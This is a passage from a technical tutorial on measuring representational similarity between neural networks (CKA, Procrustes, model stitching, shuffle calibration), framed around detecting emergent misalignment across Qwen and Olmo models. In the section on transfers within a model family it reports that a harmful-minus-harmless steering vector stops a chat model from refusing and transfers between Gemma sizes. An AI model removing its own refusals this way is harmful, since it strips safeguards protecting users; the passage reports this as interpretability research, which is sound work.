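The square shows how the choice of penalty produces the difference between CKA and CCA. CKA corresponds to a penalty on the weights (with $G_X$ equal to the identity). If the target is the first coordinate of A, $(1,1,-1,-1)$, the readout from A returns the target, and the readout from C returns nine times the target, because a small weight on C's long axis already produces a large signal. For the second coordinate, both readouts return the target itself. The first coordinate therefore contributes nine times as much to the average as the second, and the normalised total is again 0.78. CCA corresponds to a penalty on the predictions, which doesn't penalise large weights as such, so both layers return both targets exactly and the score is 1.

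Averaging over random targets is a strange choice if one cares about a single property, because almost all of those targets are arbitrary labellings of the inputs that nobody would want to predict. For example, the two small networks from the background section both output 1 when exactly one of their input bits is 1. Linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.04, even though the layers agree completely on the one target that matters to either network. Their canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and the direction with a correlation of 1 is whether exactly one bit is on. Both layers encode this perfectly, as they must for the output to be right.

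Harvey and colleagues suggest that one could test a specific hypothesis by fixing the target instead of averaging. For emergent misalignment, $z$ could mark which answers are harmful. A good match would show that one can read harmfulness the same way from both models, which is much closer to the question than a CKA over everything the layers encode. It would still not show how either model arrives at a harmful answer, since two models can agree on the target but compute it differently, as the two small networks do.

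The researchers are cautious about inferring anything about function from geometry. They cite earlier work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, where networks with different architectures solved a task with similar internal dynamics but different representational geometry. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, classes RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) as readout-based scores, and notes that their inventors never meant them to establish that two systems share a circuit.

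All of these scores also depend on the inputs used to compute them. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, tested whether networks that represent ordinary images similarly also ignore the same changes to those images. They trained two ResNet-18 image classifiers from different random weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, linear CKA between the layers just before the output was 0.967. They then searched for altered images that the first network represented almost exactly like the originals, and used CKA to compare the second network's representations of the originals and the altered copies. If the networks ignored the same changes, this score should have been close to 1. It was about 0.6, whichever network was used to find the altered images. The two networks gave the same label to only 52% of the altered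 images found with one network and 35% of those found with the other.

A second pair, trained to resist small adversarial changes to the images, had a slightly lower CKA of 0.937 on ordinary images. On the altered images, its CKA was about 0.94, and the two networks agreed on roughly 90% of the labels.

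## Procrustes alignment and other fitted maps between models

A fitted map is a rotation or linear function, learned from paired activations on the same inputs, that carries one model's activations into the other's space. The error that remains after fitting serves as a dissimilarity score. The map can also translate a direction found in the Qwen model into one for the Olmo model, which CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap cannot do because they only measure similarity.

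### The best rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation (reflections are also allowed) that brings one representation as close as possible to another. We first centre the columns of $X$ and $Y$ and divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that position and overall size no longer count. For layers of equal width we then look for the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises

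$$\|X-YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2+\|YQ\|_F^2-2\,\text{tr}(X^\top YQ) = 2-2\,\text{tr}(X^\top YQ).$$

The last step holds because a rotation doesn't change the size of $Y$. What remains is to make the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition of the cross-product, $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$. Then

$$\text{tr}(X^\top YQ)=\text{tr}(\Sigma\,U^\top QV)=\sum_i\sigma_i z_{ii},$$

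where the $z_{ii}$ are the diagonal entries of $U^\top QV$. This product is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the best choice makes it the identity matrix. That gives

$$Q=UV^\top,\qquad d^2 = 2-2\sum_i\sigma_i.$$

The squared distance is 0 when a rotation turns one representation into the other, and 2 when no unit in $X$ covaries with any unit in $Y$.

For A and C in the four-point example (the square and the wide rectangle), the cross-product is diagonal, with entries 12 and 4. The norms are $\sqrt8$ and $\sqrt{40}$, and dividing by their product gives singular values of 0.671 and 0.224, so $d^2 = 2-2(0.894)\approx 0.21$. No rotation improves the fit, because the mismatch comes entirely from the stretch. For the two rectangles C and D, $d^2$ is 0.8.

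Procrustes distance weights each direction by its variance, while CKA weights it by the variance squared. In the earlier example, two layers had ten matching directions, and an eleventh, with a tenth of the variance, tracked harm in only one model. CKA falls short of 1 by 0.001 in that case, and the sum of singular values used in Procrustes distance falls short by 0.01. The Procrustes shortfall is ten times larger but still easy to miss.

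Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much this matters in BERT, an early language model from Google. They deleted the smallest principal components (the directions of least variance) from its last layer until the layer was further from the original than two BERTs trained from different random weights are from each other. Measured by CKA, this required deleting 97% of the components, which cut the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the layer from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. It required deleting about 85% under Procrustes (70% accuracy) and about 55% under PWCCA (75% accuracy). But PWCCA was so sensitive to the random starting weights that it rated layer 7 of one BERT as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the first. Procrustes could distinguish layers across networks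 once they were four or five layers apart.

### Unequal widths, and distances that add up

When the widths differ, you can add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix (3,072 for Qwen and Olmo) or reduce both matrices to the same number of principal components, which discards information. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, prefer to define the distance by the singular-value formula, since the cross-product exists for any two widths. This gives the same result as padding, because columns of zeros only add singular values of zero. The map then places Qwen's 2,048 dimensions inside Olmo's 5,120 without distorting them, and any variance Olmo has in the other 3,072 dimensions counts as mismatch.

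Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, showed that distances of this kind are true metrics. They are zero only for equivalent representations, they are the same in both directions, and they obey the triangle inequality: the distance from $X$ to $Z$ is never more than the distance from $X$ to $Y$ plus that from $Y$ to $Z$. The proof is short. Let $Q_1$ be the best rotation of $Y$ onto $X$, and $Q_2$ the best rotation of $Z$ onto $Y$. Doing one after the other is also a rotation, so

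$$d(X,Z)\le\|X-ZQ_2Q_1\|\le\|X-YQ_1\|+\|YQ_1-ZQ_2Q_1\| = d(X,Y)+d(Y,Z).$$

The final equality holds because $Q_1$ rotates $Y$ and $ZQ_2$ together, which preserves the distance between them. The same argument works for any family of distance-preserving maps that contains the inverse of each map and the composition of any two. Permutations form such a family, but arbitrary linear maps don't because they can change distances.

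The squared distance is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality (for points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, $1+1<4$), so we take the square root of the 0.21 above, which is 0.46, before adding it to another distance. Williams and colleagues used one minus the sum of singular values, which is half the squared distance, and found that about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of image classifiers were involved in at least one violation, as were 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions. A true metric is useful for comparing many models because if a 3-billion-parameter model is close to an 8-billion one, and the 8-billion one is close to a 32-billion one, the smallest and largest can't be far apart. The usual forms of CKA, CCA and RSA don't guarantee this.

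### From paired units to stitched networks

Some maps are stricter than a rotation, and others are more flexible. The strictest is a permutation, which pairs each unit in one layer with exactly one unit in the other. Standard algorithms find the best pairing quickly, but the two layers must have equal width.

Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced, lifts that restriction by letting a unit split its weight among several partners. If the layers have $N_x$ and $N_y$ units, the squared distance is

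$$\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2,\qquad P_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_jP_{ij}=\tfrac1{N_x},\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=\tfrac1{N_y},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns of the two activation matrices. Every unit has to give away all of its weight, and every unit on the other side has to receive its full share. Looking up the best partner for each unit, as Li and colleagues did with AlexNet in 2015, has no such bookkeeping, and it can mislead. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ have three units each with nothing in common, and $Z$ contains all six. The best-partner score is 1 between $X$ and $Z$, 1 between $Y$ and $Z$, and 0 between $X$ and $Y$. A wide layer looks similar to everything. The corresponding soft-matching score gives $Z$ a similarity of 0.5 to each.

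Rotating a network's activations changes the soft-matching score, so the score can detect agreement between individual units, which Procrustes alignment cannot. Khosla and Williams took pairs of image classifiers and gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random set of axes. The match got steadily worse, even between different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and different training sets, so the individual units of these networks agree more than they would by chance. Khosla and Williams suggest that the nonlinearity may favour certain axes because it acts on each unit separately. A transformer's residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so I don't expect the effect to be as strong there.

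An affine map, $Y\approx XM+b$, is more flexible than a rotation because it can also stretch, shear and discard directions, so it turns A into C with no error. Ridge regression, the usual way to fit one, adds a penalty on the size of $M$ to reduce overfitting. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in $Y$ that the map predicts, and it depends on which model is being predicted. For example, the two small networks from the background section both detect whether exactly one of two bits is on, but the first network's hidden layer predicts 9% of the variance in the second's, while the second's predicts 33% of the variance in the first's. As in CCA, an affine map can also fit unrelated numbers perfectly when there are more units than inputs, so the score has to come from inputs not used for fitting. Williams and colleagues found that more flexible maps need more inputs to give a stable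 estimate.

Model stitching passes the output of one model's early layers through a map into another model's later layers, then checks the final output. The map can be trained on that final output alone, in which case the mapped activations need not resemble the second model's own activations.

The small networks show that a stitch can succeed even when the two hidden layers work differently. An affine map, fitted by least squares, takes the first network's hidden layer to the second's, and the second network computes the output from the result. The output is right on all four inputs, although the map predicts only 9% of the variance in the second network's hidden layer. The stitch works because the map preserves whether exactly one bit is on, which is all the second network's last step needs.

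Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of language models from the same family. For each pair, they jointly fitted two affine maps, one predicting the larger model's activations from the smaller's and the other doing the reverse. They added a penalty for failing to recover the smaller model's original activations after mapping up and back down. The table gives the resulting next-token prediction loss (lower is better).

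| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to normal and take them as support for a weak form of universality. The hybrids clearly work, since guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. But every hybrid in the table does worse than the smaller model alone. For Gemma, the loss of 3.28 means the 9B model, when fed by the 2B model, assigns the correct next token about 2.5 times less probability on average than it normally would.

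### A freer map finds more agreement and proves less

A map with more freedom always fits at least as well on the inputs used to fit it. But it also fits models that have less in common, so a good fit rules out less. Khosla and Williams saw this when they compared image networks with human brain scans. Linear regression gave convolutional networks and transformers similar scores in three visual pathways. Soft matching distinguished the two architectures, and also the pathways. Its results matched what neuroscientists expected, which is encouraging, but there is no known correct answer for the brain to check them against.

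Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, set up a test in which the right answer was known. For each of 20 vision models, they fitted a linear transformation of its representation to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used the fitted model to generate artificial judgments with as much randomness as people show, and fitted new transformations to these judgments for all 20 models, including the one that had generated them. If predictive accuracy identifies the right representation, the generating model should predict those judgments best.

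With a few thousand judgments to fit, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time (chance would be 5%), and with 4.2 million it still ranked first less than 80% of the time. The errors were systematic, as one model, a ResNet-50 version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly ranked first on data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Models whose geometry had to change a lot to fit the human data were the hardest to recover, presumably because little of their original geometry remained. When Avitan and Golan restricted the transformation, the models predicted human judgments less accurately but became easier to tell apart.

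These were noisy choices among three pictures, and a language model's activations carry far more information. Avitan and Golan cite an earlier test on noise-free activations in which linear regression, scored on new inputs, correctly identified most but not all of the networks. So the 80% ceiling doesn't transfer to a comparison of Qwen with Olmo, but the underlying problem does. If an affine map predicts Olmo's activations well from Qwen's, one should also check how well an affine map can predict them from a model known to work differently.

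### Why steering vectors and probes need different rules

Suppose an affine map carries the small model's activations to the large one's, $h_L\approx Mh_S+b$, and a separately fitted map goes back, $h_S\approx Rh_L+c$. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, and adding it before the map gives

$$M(h_S+\delta)+b=(Mh_S+b)+M\delta,$$

so the large model's version is $M\delta$, and the offset $b$ drops out. A probe, by contrast, is a linear readout, with weights $w$ and score $w^\top h_S$. To use it on the large model, we first bring the large model's activation back:

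$$w^\top(Rh_L+c)=(R^\top w)^\top h_L+\text{constant}.$$

The probe is therefore mapped by the transpose of the *reverse* map. Both $M\delta$ and $R^\top w$ have 5,120 entries in our example, so using the wrong rule won't raise an error.

The stretch from A to C shows the difference with two units, where $M$ multiplies the first coordinate by 3. The steering vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(3,1)$, because a step along the first axis has to be three times as long. The probe $(1,1)$ becomes $(\tfrac13,1)$, because the first coordinate it reads is now three times as large. For a rotation, the inverse equals the transpose, so the two rules give the same vector. When the widths are equal and the map is invertible, researchers can compute one rule from the other. When the widths differ, $M$ has no inverse, and researchers usually fit the reverse map separately.

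Chen and colleagues apply the same logic to sparse autoencoders. They transfer the encoder through the reverse map because it reads activations, and the decoder through the forward map because it writes to them. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) transfer a steering vector $\delta$ as $M\delta+b$. By the argument above, the offset $b$ doesn't belong there, and a large one would push every transferred vector in the same direction.

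### Transfers within a model family

Bello and colleagues propose that an affine map relates the representation spaces of models with the same tokenizer and training data, because each space is a projection of one universal space. They fitted maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B and used them to transfer steering vectors between the models. One vector, the average difference between activations on harmless and harmful requests, can stop a chat model from refusing. Transferred in either direction, it worked about as well as a vector computed in the receiving model, with each data point based on 15 sampled responses. On most tasks in a set of multiple-choice tests, the 9B model's answers under the transferred vector correlated highly with its answers under its own vector.

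Their other piece of evidence is much weaker than they take it to be. They predicted the 16,384 decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder for the 2B model from those of one for the 9B model, matching them by index. They took the resulting error of about 114 as a sign of a close linear relation. But the order of latents in an autoencoder is arbitrary. If the directions have length one, as is common, a regression with 3,584 predictors on unrelated directions would leave an error of $\sqrt{16384-3584}\approx113$. The random matrices they used for comparison gave a much larger error only because those matrices had larger entries.

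*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits a map between two models using only their unembedding vectors for 100,000 shared tokens, so it needs no text. A model compares these vectors with its final activation to choose the next token. Steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model usually shifted its multiple-choice answers in much the same way as its own vectors did, on behaviours such as sycophancy and survival instinct. The method depends on the models having similar unembeddings, and those of different-sized Gemma 2 models were much less alike than those of the Llama 3 or GPT-2 models.

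Chen and colleagues found more uneven results in Gemma. For each of several European languages, they built a steering vector from the average difference between that language's tokens and English tokens, and used it to make the model answer English prompts in that language. Vectors transferred between the 2B and 9B models worked on average, but the languages fell into two groups. For some, the transferred vector did about as well as the model's own, and for others it did almost nothing. More frequent languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than language vectors.

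Chen and colleagues saw a similar split among autoencoder latents in GPT-2. Latents that respond to sentence structure mostly transferred, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, with few in between. If harmful advice behaves like a topic, we could infer little from a good average fit between two models about whether that particular direction transfers. One transferred latent is interesting because it affects computation, switching off a particular attention head in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it also switched off a head, but it switched another one on, and they could not explain why.

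*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest jump in model size so far. Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often stop to check work that is already right. Vitenko built a direction in the 1.7B model that suppresses these checks, mapped it to three larger models with ridge regression, and added it at paragraph breaks during the reasoning. At strength 1, the vector is as long as the activation it is added to.

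| Qwen3 model | Strength | Tokens saved, 400 MATH questions | Accuracy change, MATH (points) | Accuracy change, competition problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings look so constant partly because Vitenko tuned the strength for each model to bring its savings on practice questions close to those of the 1.7B model. The control is better evidence, because random directions sent through the same maps made the output 3 to 7% *longer*. On the 8B and 30B models, the transferred direction also saved more than a mean-difference direction built from the target's own activations. So the later layers of all four models react to this direction in a similar way. These results don't show what makes each model start a check, and the losses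 on competition problems suggest that the direction removes useful checks along with useless ones.

### Transfers between families

All of those pairs share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, unlike Qwen2.5 and Olmo. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Because these models use different tokenizers, they took one activation per text, at its last token. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia passages, then carried directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between each pair of models, using the proper rule for each direction.

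The choice of direction matters even within one model. Near its best setting, a probe that adjusts for how activations vary within each class ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the plain mean difference. But when steering towards truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. Haseeb and Tahir's misalignment direction is a mean difference, so it may be better for changing a model than for detecting misalignment in one.

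Probes transferred between models better than mean differences did. In all twelve cases (six ordered pairs, two concepts), a transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and in eleven of the twelve cases it kept less than the probe did. Sadeghi and Becker had set thresholds in advance for calling a concept shared, and nine cases were inconclusive by those thresholds. The probe figures also overstate how well the probes transferred, because the target's own probes are so close to perfect that the scale leaves little room for a gap. On a scale without that ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79%.

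The maps may partly explain why models from different families seem more similar in how they read a concept than in how they act on it. They predicted 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Someone who wants to carry a direction for harmful advice from Qwen to Olmo should therefore check the map on harmful advice as well as on Wikipedia.

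## False similarity and how to calibrate a score

Testing a fitted map on new inputs shows whether it has merely memorised the old ones. CKA has no fitting step, so this test doesn't apply to it, but it can also be high when two representations are unrelated. For example, two activation matrices of independent Gaussian random numbers, each with 512 inputs and 2,048 units, have a linear CKA of about 0.8 and an mKNN with $k=10$ of about 0.02. The score a measure gives to unrelated representations is its null baseline, and a raw score means little until one knows that baseline.

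### Why wide layers look alike

CKA compares two tables of dot products between inputs. The diagonal of each table holds the dot product of every input with itself, which for these random matrices is about 2,048. The dot product of two different inputs is a random number around zero, typically about $\sqrt{2048}\approx45$ in size. There are only 512 diagonal entries against $512\times511$ others, but they are so large that they make up most of the sum of squares:

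$$\frac{512\cdot2048^2}{512\cdot2048^2+512\cdot511\cdot2048}=\frac{2048}{2048+511}\approx0.80.$$

Any two such tables have nearly the same diagonal. Their other entries have nothing in common, so the products of those entries cancel out, and CKA is about 0.80. For $n$ inputs and $d$ units, the baseline is roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{d_x}{n+d_x}\cdot\frac{d_y}{n+d_y}}\quad\text{when the widths differ.}$$

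Larger models can appear to agree more just because they are wider. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls this the width confounder.

Width does not affect the baseline of mKNN. If two models are unrelated, an input's $k$ neighbours in the second model are a random draw from the other $n-1$ inputs, so on average a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of its neighbours are the same in both models. The table shows the results of both formulas for random matrices as wide as the Qwen and Olmo models (2,048 and 5,120 units).

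| Inputs | Linear CKA, nothing shared | mKNN (k = 10), nothing shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 512 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 1,344 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| 60,000 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

The first row shows the result one would get with the 50 pairs of responses used for Haseeb and Tahir's misalignment direction, and the third row shows the result one would get with their 1,344 sampled answers.

Real layers are usually less extreme, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, then the effective dimension, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, roughly replaces $d$ in the formula. A layer with an effective dimension of 50 would have a baseline of only 0.09 on 512 inputs. The effective dimension differs between models and even between layers, so the right baseline can't be looked up in a table. Gröger and colleagues tested pretrained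 image models on the same 1,024 images and found that the necessary correction grew with width (a correlation of 0.88).

Width also inflates CKA when two representations do share something. Suppose that half the variance in each of the two random layers comes from a shared signal. CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but with 512 inputs it is about 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for layers that share nothing.

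The baseline for Procrustes similarity also grows with width. In the same experiments, the baseline for RSA stays near zero at every width, because RSA leaves out the diagonal entries that cause this growth and correlates the rest.

### The best of 2,304 comparisons

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers to compare, so they often score every pair and report the highest score. Qwen's 36 layers and Olmo's 64 make 2,304 pairs. The highest of many chance scores is always above their average, and it rises with the number of pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for 2,304 pairs, and about 2.5 for the 144 pairs between two 12-layer models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so there are fewer independent scores than pairs, but the inflation still grows with depth. Gröger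 and colleagues found this in artificial models of pure noise with 2 to 128 layers.

Searching over many pairs raises the baseline more when chance scores vary more widely. For mKNN on 512 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.002, so a search over 2,304 pairs would raise the baseline only from 0.020 to roughly 0.026. With 50 inputs, it would rise from 0.20 to about 0.26. CKA has a further problem because its baselines differ between layers, and the search tends to pick layers with high baselines.

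### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline from the data themselves. Their method works for any score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing of inputs, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that each input in the first model sits opposite a random input in the second, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times with new shuffles. They recommend at least 200.
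3. Sort all $K+1$ scores, including $s_{\text{obs}}$, and take the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 191st score, which leaves ten above it.
4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

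A shuffle preserves each model's width, variances and distances between inputs, and removes only the correspondence between the two models. If there was no correspondence to begin with, the true pairing is another random pairing, equally likely to land in any of the 201 positions. The chance that it lands in the top ten is $10/201$, just under 5%.

Take the observed CKA of 0.85 from the layers that share half their variance, and suppose the shuffles put the threshold at 0.81. Then

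$$s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{0.85-0.81}{1-0.81}\approx0.21.$$

After calibration, a score that looked like near-identity is about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is slightly below the 0.25 that unlimited inputs would give, because the threshold lies above the average shuffled score of 0.80. Rescaling from that average instead would give $0.05/0.20=0.25$. Gröger and colleagues also tested this variant and found that it removed the false baseline too. Since the calibrated score depends on the choice of $\alpha$, they report it with a $p$-value, which is the share of the $K+1$ scores that are at least as high as the observed one.

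When the reported score is the highest of many layer pairs, the whole search has to be repeated for each shuffle. Each repeat applies one shuffle to every layer of the Olmo model, recomputes all 2,304 scores and keeps the highest. The threshold is then calculated from 200 of these maxima and the observed one. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the shuffled search has as many separate chances of a high score as the real one. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because about 115 of 2,304 unrelated pairs would clear a 5% threshold by chance.

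The procedure takes little compute for CKA and mKNN because a shuffle only relabels existing tables. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA, or less than a minute in total for Qwen and Olmo. Other groups have begun to use it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies it to every measure it compares. Calibration removed most of the upward trend in CKA that had seemed to support the platonic hypothesis, but not the trend in mKNN.

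The 5% guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. Suppose several of the 1,344 answers are to the same question. Both models will probably place those answers close together, and shuffling answers individually scatters them, so the threshold comes out too low. The remedy is to keep these groups together when shuffling, for example by moving whole blocks of answers. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on EEG recordings, faces the same problem with neighbouring moments in time. It slides one sequence against the other, wrapping the end round to the start, so that each moment keeps its neighbours.

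Shuffling only among answers on the same topic would keep the models' agreement about topics in the baseline. A score above that baseline would have to come from a finer distinction, perhaps the one between harmful and harmless advice.

### Debiased CKA

For CKA alone there is a formula that removes the width effect without any shuffling. Because the trouble comes from the diagonals, it sets them to zero in both tables, giving $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$, and adjusts the centring to match. With $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, the sum in CKA's numerator becomes

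$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\,\mathbf 1\right].$$

Debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. It is close to 0 for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units to other random matrices with between 10 and 250,000 units. By the approximation above, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. It did rise steeply with width, while debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width.

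Gröger and colleagues found that shuffling and debiasing give nearly the same answer for a single pair of layers. Debiased CKA is therefore the simpler choice when a researcher has chosen the layers beforehand. It does not correct for a search over layers, and mKNN has no equivalent formula.

The formula also assumes that the activation matrix contains every unit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that when the units are only a sample, as in brain recordings, the formula's denominator is still biased, which lowers the score. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary CKA and CCA also underestimate the true similarity when few neurons are available, because the main directions of the sample differ from those of the whole population. All of a language model's units are available, so the problem arises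 only if someone discards some to save memory.

### A few enormous activations

Some distortions survive both corrections because the agreement or disagreement they produce is real but irrelevant. Language models produce some of these themselves, through massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts a working definition of these as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them at extremely few tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they occur in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at tokens with little meaning such as full stops, and persist from the early layers to the middle ones.

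Qwen and Olmo models seem to differ in this respect. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller relative of our Qwen model. In models of that kind, one or two directions explain 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the largest values reached only 30 to 40, and it took hundreds of directions to explain as much variance.

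CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so one direction can dominate the score. If one direction holds half the variance and 500 others share the rest equally, the first gets 99.8% of the weight within its layer. A token-by-token CKA will therefore be close to 1 if two models both have a spike at the first token, whatever else they compute, and it may be low if only one has the spike, even though everything else matches.

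Averaging activations over a response doesn't necessarily help. If one token has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate, it contributes 80 to that coordinate's average in a 100-token response but only 40 in a 200-token response, so the averaged activation mostly depends on length. Two models with this property will score as similar because their averages both vary with response length, and no shuffled baseline will correct for that.

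*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) clips activations at the 95th percentile of their absolute values and scales each vector to length one before computing debiased CKA. Clipping alters the representation, and a massive activation might do something useful in the network, so the score is worth reporting both with and without clipping.

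### Noise and the choice of text

Random noise in the activations can raise ordinary CKA because it spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the baseline. When Gröger and colleagues added noise to a shared signal until no signal was detectable, raw scores stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

Noise in the training data has the opposite effect, and it makes the networks themselves differ. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. For a simple linear network they could calculate the correlation $\rho$ between what the two copies learn. With $r$ for the number of training examples per input dimension and $S$ for the ratio of signal to noise,

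$$\rho=\frac{S}{S+\frac{1}{r-1}}\quad(r>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{r\,S}{S+\frac{1}{1-r}}\quad(r<1).$$

With equal amounts of signal and noise ($S=1$), the correlation is 0.17 at $r=0.5$, 0.09 at $r=1.1$ and 0.80 at $r=5$. It is lowest near $r=1$, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise. Umar and Laio saw the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real classification data, using a measure based on nearest neighbours. Pairs of networks that did better on new data were not always more alike.

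Two models fine-tuned on small, messy datasets could look different because each has fitted its own noise. Fine-tuning the same model twice, on different samples of the data, would show how much dissimilarity to expect from fitting noise alone.

The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of score. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene, then compared its activations with those of a vision model that saw the images. Averaging over the tokens that Qwen generated gave a debiased CKA of 0.410, while averaging over the prompt tokens gave 0.184 for the same captions and models.

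They also had Qwen and an Olmo model read each other's text. In Qwen's activations, similarity to the vision model kept rising as they averaged over more of Qwen's own words. With Olmo's words it rose and then fell, perhaps because Olmo's text contained errors that conflicted with what Qwen had learned, such as moving a Dublin power station to Ontario. This complicates comparisons of misaligned models. If both models get identical inputs, at least one of them reads answers it did not write, but if each writes its own answers, the rows of the two matrices no longer describe the same text.

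### Why an untrained network is a separate baseline

Two networks can also agree because both pass on similarities already present in the inputs. Similar images produce similar activations in almost any network, trained or not. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between two image classifiers with random weights, but 0.95 between a pretrained classifier and its fine-tuned copy, which should have much more in common.

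Shuffling cannot detect this because it breaks the link between the models and the inputs. The shuffled scores contain none of the similarity that the inputs contribute, so all of that similarity raises the true pairing's score above the baseline. In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts formed 20 tight clusters, one for each topic. An untrained transformer gives each token a random vector, so texts that share many words end up close together. Suppose that this reproduces the 20 clusters in two untrained models, but that their neighbours within each cluster are unrelated. The models would then share about a fifth of their neighbours, as before. The shuffled baseline is $10/999$, or about 1%, so the calibrated score would indicate a clear similarity between the models even though neither has learned anything.

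Gröger and colleagues tested their method on unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But those inputs were Gaussian noise, with no clusters or repeated words for the networks to carry into their representations.

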